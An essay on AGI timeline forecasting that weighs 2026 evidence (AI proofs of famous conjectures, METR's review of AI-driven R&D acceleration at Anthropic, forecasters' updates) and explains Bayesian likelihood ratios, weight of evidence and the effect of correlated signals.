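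Investment makes growth even harder to interpret because it includes the construction of data centres, which adds to growth before anyone knows how useful their AI will be. Investment was one of the main reasons growth sped up in the third quarter. Five large technology companies made about $450 billion of capital investments in 2025, equal to about 1.5% of American GDP, though they spent some of it abroad or on imported equipment. People with short timelines may see this spending as a sign that investors expect AI to be enormously valuable, while people with long timelines may see a bubble, or a sensible bet on a useful but ordinary technology.

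Business use of AI might separate the scenarios better. Economists expected generative AI to assist with 8% of American work hours in 2030 under slow progress, 13% under moderate and 24% under rapid, a threefold range. But the baseline estimate Murphy and colleagues used for late 2024 ranged from 1.6% to 6.6%, so measurement would have to improve. An assisted hour can also mean anything from checking an email to handing over a whole project, and AGI would matter mainly for handing over whole projects.

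### Why adoption delays the signal

AI can improve a great deal without much effect on these statistics. By late 2026, the best model, with a time horizon of about a working week, had probably met the slow scenario's programming standard four years early. But productivity growth over the year was only slightly above the 1.9% average of the previous five years.

The economists had expected delays like this. They most often attributed modest growth to slow and uneven adoption, pointing out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity measurably. Companies have to reorganise work around a new technology before they gain much from it. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that some economists also expected shortages of chips and energy, and thought an ageing population and trade wars could offset part of any gain.

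Suppose that AI able to raise the country's output by 30% becomes available at the start of 2028, and companies adopt it steadily over 20 years. It would add about 1.3 points to annual growth from 2028 on, which covers only two of the five years from 2025 to 2029. The five-year average would rise by about half a point, and a recession that took 2.5 points off a single year's growth would cancel that out.

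## The mathematics results of 2026: a large surprise and unequal updates

In 2026, AI settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which few forecasters had expected so soon. Growth and productivity figures, however, moved little. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his timeline by years, largely because of mathematics, while the researcher Ege Erdil still put full automation well over a decade away.

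### From May to November

In May, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős, and in July Claude Fable 5 settled the 1939 Jacobian conjecture, as Fortune (2026) reported. On 1 September, OpenAI set a new internal model to work on every open Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for each of the seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one before 2026.

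About 10,000 AI agents solved a Millennium Prize Problem within 88 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. They proved that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, part of an idealised fluid can speed up without limit in a finite time. A second AI model took 17 more hours to translate the argument into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The computing cost several million dollars.

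In October, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to many optimisation problems. The same month, a proof from an internal Anthropic model refuted two standard assumptions about the least time computers need to find three numbers that add up to zero and to find the shortest routes across a network.

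The last result concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and limits how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Claude had tried to prove it in August and failed, but it made progress on a related problem, described in Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). The hypothesis is a claim about infinitely many points, and Claude raised the proven minimum share that obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. But according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the hypothesis itself was no closer to a proof than a week earlier.

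On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). There is no readable version. Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as quoted in Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026).

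### A feat the skeptics thought more likely

The 2023 adversarial collaboration asked about results like these, specifically whether AI would, by 2030, be responsible for solving an unsolved Millennium Prize problem, an unsolved problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, or the Collatz conjecture. The concerned group's median forecast was 10% and the skeptics' was 20%.

Under Rosenberg and colleagues' published rules, AI is "responsible" if a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers judges that people found the key pieces of the solution by prompting an AI system. A strict panel might hesitate over Navier–Stokes, because two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had already devised the strategy, which builds a solution out of infinitely many layers. Their version needed an irregular outside force acting on the fluid, and the prize problem allows only a smooth one. OpenAI's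 agents found a version that meets this requirement. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician working on related problems, appeared to suggest that the agents might have benefited from unpublished work he and Alpöge had done, but that work had also relied on OpenAI's models.

The panel could also answer "yes" on the basis of the Riemann proof. Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Since either problem would be enough, the answer is almost certainly "yes".

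The likelihood ratio is therefore 20/10, or 2, in favour of the skeptics' near-term forecasts. Someone who gave each group's forecasts a 50% chance of being the better ones should now give the skeptics' 67%. The groups differed on AI risk, so this isn't evidence for long timelines, but it does show that people who worry less about AI don't always expect less of it. Mathematics and coding were the only two questions about AI capabilities on which the skeptics' median was higher. The skeptics may have seen both as narrow skills that AI could master while remaining harmless, but this is a guess, because participants gave only brief reasons for these quick forecasts.

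The result also came early, in September 2026, about halfway between the forecasts and the start of 2030. If each group had spread its probability evenly over that period, the skeptics would have given about a 10% chance of a solution by then, and the concerned group about 5%. Both groups should therefore be more surprised than their original probabilities imply, but the likelihood ratio between them is still about 2.

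Participants didn't expect their forecasts of catastrophe to change much if AI solved one of the problems. The concerned group's median was 20% if it did and 23.75% if it didn't, so the typical concerned participant expected to be slightly less worried after a success. The skeptics' median was 0.12% if AI succeeded and 0.10% if it didn't. On these medians, success leaves the two groups about 20 points apart, and failure would have left them almost 24 apart. But learning whether AI succeeded was expected to widen the middle pair's disagreement by about 1.6%, so some participants must have expected to react differently from what the medians suggest. As with the coding question, none of these numbers measures a change in timelines.

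### What other forecasters had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave higher probabilities over a longer period. In results that Murphy and colleagues published in November 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help mathematicians with one by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of the panel put the chance above 81%, and the least optimistic quarter below 30%.

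AI found a solution in ten months. If we count only the fact that it did so by 2040, the likelihood ratio between an optimist who gave this an 81% chance and a pessimist who gave it 30% is 2.7. The early date makes the evidence stronger. If each expert thought the yearly chance was constant, the optimist would have given a solution within ten months about a 9% chance, the median expert about 5% and the pessimist about 2%. The ratio between the optimist and the pessimist is then about 4.5, which would raise a 50% belief in the optimist's view to 82%.

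That is strong evidence about who understood AI's progress in mathematics. It bears on AGI timelines only if the optimists about mathematics also had short timelines, and the panel wasn't sorted that way. A forecaster could have given 81% because they thought proofs suited computers, and still have expected AGI in 2060.

A stricter Metaculus (2024) question requires an AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. In June 2026, its 17 forecasters had a median date of December 2035 and put a 26.5% chance on this happening before 2030. A journal will have trouble refereeing 17 million lines of code, so the question could stay open for a while even though AI has done the mathematics. Later changes in the forecast would partly reflect what people expect journals to do.

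The proof also settles part of Yudkowsky and Christiano's 2021 exchange about the Riemann hypothesis. It came while world growth was far below 7%, which Christiano had given a one-in-three chance. Yudkowsky's forecast was 40% to 65%. If the two forecasts are similar enough to compare, the likelihood ratio in Yudkowsky's favour is between 1.2 and 2, which is weak evidence about takeoff speed.

### Everyone moved, by different amounts

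Patel explained his change of mind on 13 November, a week before the Riemann proof. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

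Mathematics was "a really important update" for him, but not the only one. He also cited METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, and Anthropic's report that Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. We therefore can't tell from his essay how far the proofs alone would have moved him. He should also have moved less on the Riemann proof than someone who had ignored the summer's results, because he had already counted Navier–Stokes, which made a success on Riemann more likely.

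Two weeks later, Patel hosted a discussion between Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The table compares what four people said in November with their earlier views. Each row mixes different definitions, so the sizes of the changes are approximate.

| | Earlier view | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | 60% chance of AGI by 2040 (mid-2025) | AI equals the best experts in every field by 2030 |
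| Erdil | Median of 2045 for full automation of remote work | Median of 2040 for full automation; 10–20% chance of an intelligence explosion within three years |
| Kokotajlo | 50% chance before 2029 of AI researchers that a company would choose over its best human team (August 2026) | Full automation of AI research slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Christiano | 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040 (2022) | One-in-three chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year |

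Patel's earlier figure comes from an interview on the Limitless Podcast, and Christiano's latest comes from Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Christiano's change is the largest, but it spans four years of progress, and it isn't clear how much of the change came from the mathematics results.

Erdil's timeline has become shorter too. A 2025 interview he and Tamay Besiroglu gave Patel was titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. His median of 2040 is only 14 years away, which would hardly have counted as a long timeline a few years ago. But Patel moved further, so a year of very surprising results probably brought them no closer together.

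Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed most about an intelligence explosion before 2029, in which AI would rapidly improve itself until it was more capable than any human expert. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, summarised Erdil's probability as about 20% and Kokotajlo's as more than 50%. Both thought this wasn't a huge difference. If 2029 arrives without an explosion, the likelihood ratio for Kokotajlo's view over Erdil's will be at most 50/80, or 0.63, which would lower a 50% belief in Kokotajlo's view to 38% or less. If an explosion happens before then, the ratio will be at least 2.5.

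Erdil's doubts are about a later step than mathematics. Kokotajlo thinks that once AI does all of AI research, progress will more likely than not speed up a lot. That would require AI to keep finding much better ways to use a fixed supply of computing power and roughly fixed data, through many rounds of improvement. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this a high probability. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that AI can search for an argument extremely well, but not how much better a company can make its models without buying more chips. Erdil can accept everything Patel says about mathematics and still reasonably put full automation ten years later.

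### A leading case

Patel argues that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics where AI does best. OpenAI and Anthropic can measure whether a new training method improves their models, and they don't need to understand why it works. Much of the progress in AI has also come from combining existing ideas. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, and many researchers had already identified its central idea, attention. An AI that knows every subfield and never gets tired should be good at finding such combinations.

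Toby Ord objected that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. He thinks these abilities matter less in AI research, because mathematicians want theories that improve their understanding, while AI companies mostly want methods that work.

Patel's short timeline in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) depends on AI first automating AI research, which would then supply the abilities that current models lack. He doesn't claim that an AI that proves theorems can already do an office job. He repeats his long-standing view that current models are less productive because they can't learn as people do, and he calls the idea that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work "totally wrong". His argument has more steps than "AI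 can do mathematics, so it can do anything", and each step could fail.

### A special case

Progress in mathematics may instead be a poor guide to progress in other work because mathematical results are so easy to check. An AI can use Lean to check a proof at little cost and without human judgement, so it can learn from huge numbers of attempts. A lawyer or a manager may not learn for years whether a decision was good. In June 2026, Patel interviewed Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, and they discussed why real-world tasks are hard to turn into training exercises. They also discussed how it can take as long as a century to find out whether a new mathematical concept is any good.

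Another advantage of famous conjectures is that people have already stated them precisely. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord called AI's disproof of the Erdős conjecture impressive because it connected two areas that nobody had known were related. But in Wiblin's summary, Ord thought mathematicians who feared becoming obsolete were focusing too narrowly on proving formal statements. Ord also said he expected the best models to make at least one blatant error in every hour of conversation. Mathematicians can use Lean to reject such errors, but most people have to catch them themselves.

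OpenAI told its agents to try all the open Millennium Prize problems, plus a few others, and they used about 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) in total, according to figures quoted by Willison. The Millennium Prize problem they solved was one for which Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already found a promising route. An outsider who hears only about the success will therefore overestimate how good the model was on a typical problem of that difficulty. The Riemann proof weakens this point, because a second famous problem was solved 11 weeks later, but there too a mathematician chose the direction of the search.

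The proofs count against Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's argument that models which learn mostly from human writing may stall near human level, since they did not stall there in proving theorems. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will look back on the Riemann proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in mathematics. Benson-Tilsen could still answer that AI can go well beyond people wherever a computer can check its attempts, and will stall where it has only human examples to learn from. That version fits 2026 quite well, though it would have been more convincing if he had stated it beforehand.

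### What each side should expect next

Both views imply that AI will keep proving famous theorems in 2027, so another such proof would do little to show which is right. Erdil predicts that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, an online game shop. Someone who thinks mathematics is a leading case should expect that too, since games have scores. Erdil also expects AI to control robots that do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. That would make it hard to argue that AI can do only tasks a computer can mark, but it would give Erdil no reason to change his mind, because he predicted it.

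The two views differ more about work that is slow, expensive or difficult to judge:

| By the end of 2027 | If mathematics is a leading case | If mathematics is a special case |
|---|---|---|
| More proofs of famous conjectures | Very likely | Very likely |
| AI finds a training method as important as the transformer, with little human guidance | Likely | Unlikely |
| AI proposes a new theory that mathematicians take up | Quite possible | Unlikely |
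| AI gets better at messy office work as fast as at programming | Likely once AI research is automated | Unlikely |

These are inferences from the two arguments, and nobody has attached probabilities to them. The second row is probably the most useful, because AI research falls between mathematics and ordinary work. A training run produces a score, but it can take weeks and cost millions of dollars, and a trick that helps a small model may not help a large one. If AI needs thousands of full-sized runs to find a good idea, computing power will limit it in a way it didn't limit the search for a proof. If small experiments are usually a good enough guide, Patel's comparison holds.

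METR's evidence from Anthropic doesn't settle this yet, because it concerns well-specified tasks, on which both views expect AI to improve fastest.

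## The search for signals that separate the camps earlier

Some forecasters have looked for other signs that would separate short timelines from long ones, because additional famous proofs won't settle much. Early in 2025, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman described the slowest path to AGI he could defend and the fastest he could take seriously. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (Newman, 2025) then lists differences between the two paths that the public might notice within a year or two. Newman defined AGI as AI that could replace people, at a reasonable cost, in more than 95% of economic activity, including jobs that don't exist yet.

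### Newman's two scenarios

In the slow scenario, the gains from training ever-larger models fade. Reasoning models keep setting records in mathematics and coding, but only on self-contained problems with clear answers. AI agents lose track of long tasks and struggle especially with those that would take a person more than a few hours. Fixing this takes breakthroughs as big as the transformer, and such breakthroughs come only every few years. In 2035, AI is at least as much a part of daily life as the smartphone, but AGI hasn't arrived.

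AI companies in this scenario use AI wherever they can, but it only doubles the speed of the researchers looking for breakthroughs. The reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If AI does half of a job instantly and can't help with the other half, the job still takes half as long as before. Newman later titled a critique of the short-timeline case *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*.

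In the fast scenario, machine-generated training data replaces scarce human writing, and AI does a growing share of AI research, so each gain speeds up the next. Researchers also find ways for models to learn continuously and handle messy work, though Newman had no clear idea how. Even then, he found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028 without a lot of luck. Going from GPT-4 to o3 had taken about two years and one major breakthrough. AGI would need several more breakthroughs, so it should take at least twice as long.

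On the fast path, Newman expected major progress on many of his signs in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. He set no thresholds, so the last column is a rough judgement.

| Sign of a fast path | Late 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models keep improving, perhaps to superhuman scores | AI has proved several famous conjectures | Fast |
| The same training works on tasks without clear answers | Better, but still weak on METR's test of designing evaluations | Mixed |
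| Fewer silly mistakes | Ord still expected a blatant error in every hour of conversation | Slow |
| People use agents widely, and for long tasks | Coding agents have spread fast, and the best time horizon is about a working week | Fast, in programming |
| AI adapts to a job as a new hire would | None of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee | Slow |
| A larger model improves on many fronts, preferably by the end of 2025 | Anthropic's Mythos models brought a jump in 2026 | Fast, but late |
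| Spending on data centres keeps multiplying | Five companies invested about $450 billion in 2025 | Fast |
| A breakthrough each year, ideally in continuous learning | Patel thinks models still can't learn as people do | Slow |

This is well short of "nearly all", so by Newman's standard it counts against AGI in the next two years or so. He allowed that superhuman speed and knowledge might make up for a shortfall in one or two areas. But AI has done much better than in his slow scenario, especially on long programming tasks. The AI Futures Project thought the spread of coding agents in early 2026 might be an even bigger shift than the growth in time horizons.

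Some of the "fast" rows are weaker evidence than they look. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. That finding is also compatible with the slow scenario, in which reasoning models also set records. The two scenarios differ most on messy work, continuous learning and fitting in like a new hire, where AI has improved least.

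### Asking experts for better questions

Newman's list was one person's judgement. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more systematic method called conditional trees. Its staff interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about which events would substantially change their view of AI risk. A tree arranges these events by date, and each later question assumes a particular answer to the earlier ones. For example, an expert might name a sign to look for by 2030, then say what to look for next if that sign appeared. The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions.

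Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100 if the event happened. From these estimates, the institute calculated each question's VOI, the measure it also used in the adversarial collaboration. For comparison, it scored the AI questions with the most activity on two forecasting platforms. The average interview question due in 2030 was nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025).

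That is encouraging, but a question nine times better than a popular one may still be worth little. In the adversarial collaboration, most questions about AI's capabilities were worth less than 0.5% of an oracle's answer, even to the concerned group. If a popular question is worth 0.1%, one nine times better is worth only 0.9%. The scores also come from only eight people, and they measure how far each person expected to move, not whether people who disagree would end up closer together.

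The study was about extinction, so its best questions may not be the best ones for timelines, but its method should carry over. Interviewers could ask what would most change someone's probability of AGI by 2040, and people from both camps could score the answers. Metaculus put ten of the original questions to the public in *Conditional Trees* (2024), with an end date of 2100 for the set.

### AI speeding up AI research

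Newman thought the most important sign was how much AI speeds up AI research. Many people with short timelines also consider it important, because they expect AI to do much of the work of building AGI. Newman doubted that anyone outside the leading companies would see this sign, but an outside group got a look at it in late 2026.

METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October, examining Anthropic's benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, its training and staffing data, and surveys of its employees. It also interviewed about 15 employees. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

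Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Brinsa gives most of these estimates, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the one that includes other companies.

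| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other companies | 1.4 times |
| Range that wouldn't have surprised METR's team | 1.3 to 3 times |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR thought most of the alternatives in the second row fitted the data about equally well, so the benchmark scores alone are fairly weak evidence for a doubling. The team's judgement also drew on evidence it couldn't publish.

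METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80%. One researcher told the team that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

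Cotra estimated how much more productive researchers would have to be for AI progress to double in speed. A model's capabilities depend on the computing power used to train it and how efficiently its algorithms use that power. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the pace of improvement varies with the square root of each, researchers' labour has to be four to nine times as productive. Cotra guessed about ten times, because the easiest ideas are found first. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

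By the same arithmetic, researchers who work twice as fast, as in Newman's slow scenario, would improve algorithms about 1.4 times as fast. If algorithms account for half to two-thirds of progress, overall progress would be 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as before. By Mowshowitz's account, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's central estimate is well above that, but the bottom of its range isn't. If progress is 1.3 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it 1.24 times as fast, about the same as in the slow scenario.

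There may be another explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. After METR's assessment came out, the LessWrong user nostalgebraist asked why Anthropic's speed-up isn't the same gain from training models to reason, arriving a year later. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that a jump with the Mythos models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, also fitted quite well.

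If the gain was a one-off, Anthropic's progress should stay at its new rate, about 29 points a year on the company's index, but if AI is speeding up AI research, the rate should keep rising. If the rate doubled over the next year, the two paths would be less than 3 points apart after six months but about 13 after a year, which is more than the usual uncertainty in a single model's score. Anyone with the scores could probably tell the two paths apart by late 2027.

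Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" is overall progress, observed or expected, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research. In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

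In early November, Anthropic stated in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones, so the statement is partly a forecast. Anthropic's staff have better information than most forecasters, but a timeline forecaster shouldn't count the statement as a second observation alongside METR's.

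### Why computing power might still set the pace

Someone with a long timeline can accept that Anthropic has doubled its pace and still doubt that it will double again. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines two obstacles to further acceleration. A fixed amount of computing power limits how many experiments researchers can run at once, and training each new generation of AI could take months. Forethought thinks there are plausible ways around both, because better algorithms make experiments and training runs more efficient.

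Davidson thinks METR's findings rule out the strongest version of this objection, in which extra labour hardly helps unless computing power grows faster too. The findings don't rule out a limit that appears later, which Davidson had always found more plausible. Some new algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers would need larger training runs to discover their value.

Two formulas show why present progress can't separate the camps. Suppose AI multiplies researchers' labour by L while the computing power for experiments grows as before. One forecaster expects algorithms to improve √L times as fast, as in Cotra's calculation, while another expects 3L ÷ (L + 2) times as fast, which can never exceed three.

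| Researchers' labour multiplied by | Pace of algorithmic progress, no ceiling | Pace of algorithmic progress, ceiling of three |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 40 | 6.3 times | 2.9 times |
| 400 | 20 times | 3.0 times |

Until labour has quadrupled, the formulas differ by at most about 6%. The doubling that METR found would therefore be almost equally likely under both, even though only the first leads to an intelligence explosion. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That favours the first formula somewhat, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

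### Evidence that outsiders can't see

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Full access wouldn't have settled everything, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

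Secrecy limits how far an outsider can reasonably update. Suppose the private evidence is 20 times as likely if Anthropic's pace has doubled as if it hasn't. An insider who initially thought a doubling was 50% likely should move to 95%. An outsider who also started at 50% sees only METR's conclusion. If METR would announce a doubling 80% of the time when it had happened and 20% of the time when it hadn't, the announcement has a likelihood ratio of 4, and the outsider should move to only 80%.

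Outsiders would also have noticed the change later without METR. Mowshowitz says someone looking only at released models could argue for a single jump with Mythos on an otherwise unchanged trend. Scores from unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible. METR dated those models by when most of Anthropic's staff could use them, which can be well before the public hears of them. Public tests may not be a substitute for this data, because Kinniment and colleagues find that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

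The companies' own accounts are an imperfect substitute. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of later evidence, but thought Anthropic's report didn't support it. The company had surveyed too few staff and counted a missing answer as a "no".

Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's findings surprised so many people, since staff at AI companies had long said that their private information pointed to short timelines. Outsiders had some reason to discount these statements, because enthusiasts who join an AI company might say much the same thing whatever they found there. Their statements are therefore weaker evidence than an outside evaluator's.

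### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

The public may get no clear warning before AGI, even if companies publish more, as Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He began with an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. 75% of students reported the smoke when they were alone, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors who ignored it. People in a group look to each other to judge whether there is an emergency, while all of them are trying to appear calm.

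Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave. He expected no similar signal that would let people say AGI was close without seeming foolish. He also doubted that experts would see it coming, and cited Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for another fifty years, two years before the brothers' first flight.

At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of experts to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, one suggested a robot putting away the dishes without breaking them. Another suggested scoring 80 to 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to. Within months, results on that test improved unexpectedly, though not to 80%. The panelists were much more comfortable saying that AGI was decades away than making a short-term prediction that might be proved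 wrong.

Katja Grace (2021) replied in *Beyond fire alarms* that this is the wrong way to think about public discussion of AGI. Real alarms also give evidence of fire, and people often act on dangers without any one signal that makes it acceptable to act. Evidence can build up, and surveys, public statements and accidents can each make it easier to speak.

The events of late 2026 support Grace in one respect. METR's assessment was the biggest single reason Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier, and they did so while people were still arguing about what it meant. But three weeks after it appeared, Erdil's median forecast for full automation was still 2040. Yudkowsky would probably say that this is what the absence of an alarm looks like. We would expect the same forecast if Erdil had weighed the evidence carefully and found it weak, so his forecast is weak evidence about whether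 people are holding back for fear of looking foolish.

### Unlikely, late or private

The signals with the most extreme likelihood ratios are hard to use. The evaluator's finding in the 2023 adversarial collaboration had a ratio of 25, but both groups thought it unlikely by 2030. World economic growth of 15% in a year might not come for decades. The pace of research inside AI companies is a signal available now, but outsiders can't examine most of the evidence.

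This is partly a selection effect, because the camps have already accounted for the early, public signs that both expected. An early, public sign could still separate them if they gave it very different probabilities, as with continuous learning in Newman's fast and slow scenarios.

Secrecy is probably easier to change than rarity or delay. A company could publish each internal model's benchmark scores a few months late, along with the date its staff began using the model. This would show how fast the company's models were improving without revealing how it improved them. Anthropic has already let METR publish a few such scores, with the unreleased models identified only by number.

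## Adding up many weak observations

Most public evidence about AGI timelines is weak, but there is a lot of it, and a hundred weak observations can in principle be as informative as one strong one. How quickly they add up depends partly on how weak each one is, but more on whether they share a cause.

### Weight of evidence

Likelihood ratios from independent observations multiply. Three observations that each have a ratio of 2 have a combined ratio of 8, enough to raise a 50% belief to 89%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which Alan Turing found useful for codebreaking in 1941. The statistician I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, surveyed what grew out of this idea. The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and it works like this:

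log-odds after = log-odds before + weight of evidence

Good's example is a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six a third of the time. Each six doubles the odds that the die is loaded, and any other number multiplies them by 4/5. Turing measured evidence in decibans (ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor that multiplies the odds), so a six is worth about 3 decibans and any other number about −1.

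I. J. Good thought that one deciban, a likelihood ratio of about 5/4, was roughly the smallest amount of evidence that human judgement can perceive. In the earlier benchmark example, the short camp gave a hit an 80% chance and the long camp gave it 70%. A hit therefore provides only 0.6 decibans of evidence, so a forecaster who goes by feel will probably misjudge it.

The weights can simply be added only if the observations are independent given each view. This means that someone who knew which view was true, short or long, would learn nothing about one result from seeing another.

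### Counting the questions

According to Good's *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, Turing pointed out that one could estimate in advance how many trials it would take to reach a given level of confidence. The same can be done for benchmark questions. If the short view is true, AI hits the benchmark 80% of the time and misses it 20% of the time, so the average weight of evidence per question is:

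0.8 × ln(80 ÷ 70) + 0.2 × ln(20 ÷ 30) = 0.026 nats

A nat is the unit for natural logarithms. A ratio of 20 to 1, which would raise a 50% belief to 95%, is 3.0 nats. The expected evidence for the short view would therefore reach that level after about 116 independent questions.

| Probability on the short view | Probability on the long view | Average weight per question | Independent questions for 20 to 1 |
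|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 0.026 nats | 116 |
| 6% | 2% | 0.027 nats | 112 |
| 25% | 10% | 0.092 nats | 32 |
| 95% | 50% | 0.49 nats | 6 |

A hit in the second row has a ratio of 3, compared with 1.14 in the first. But even on the short view, a hit has only a 6% chance of happening, so a forecaster would need almost as many of these questions as of those with probabilities of 80% and 70%.

These are averages, and the actual evidence can differ a lot from them. Over 116 questions, we should expect about 93 hits if the short view is true and about 81 if the long view is true. Even if the short view is true, the combined ratio has about a one-in-six chance of being below 2 and a one-in-six chance of being above 200. There is also about a one-in-ten chance that the evidence will favour the long view. Good called this kind of spread "disturbing" for radar operators, who have to decide whether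 a faint signal is real.

Finding 116 questions wouldn't be hard, since the Epoch Capabilities Index alone combines dozens of benchmarks. Finding 116 independent ones probably would be.

### What a shared cause does

Suppose that, given either view, every pair of signals has a correlation of ρ. The average of n independent signals has a variance of σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of one signal. With correlation, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. So n correlated signals are worth only as much as this many independent ones:

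effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The table applies the formula to the 116 questions. The last column gives the likelihood ratio a forecaster should typically expect if the short view is true.

| Correlation ρ | Effective number out of 116 | Limit, however many questions | Typical ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 116 | none | 20 |
| 0.01 | 54 | 100 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.05 |

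At a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, 116 questions provide about as much evidence as two independent ones, and a million questions would provide about the same amount. Questions this weak could reach 20 to 1 only if ρ were below about 0.009, however many there were.

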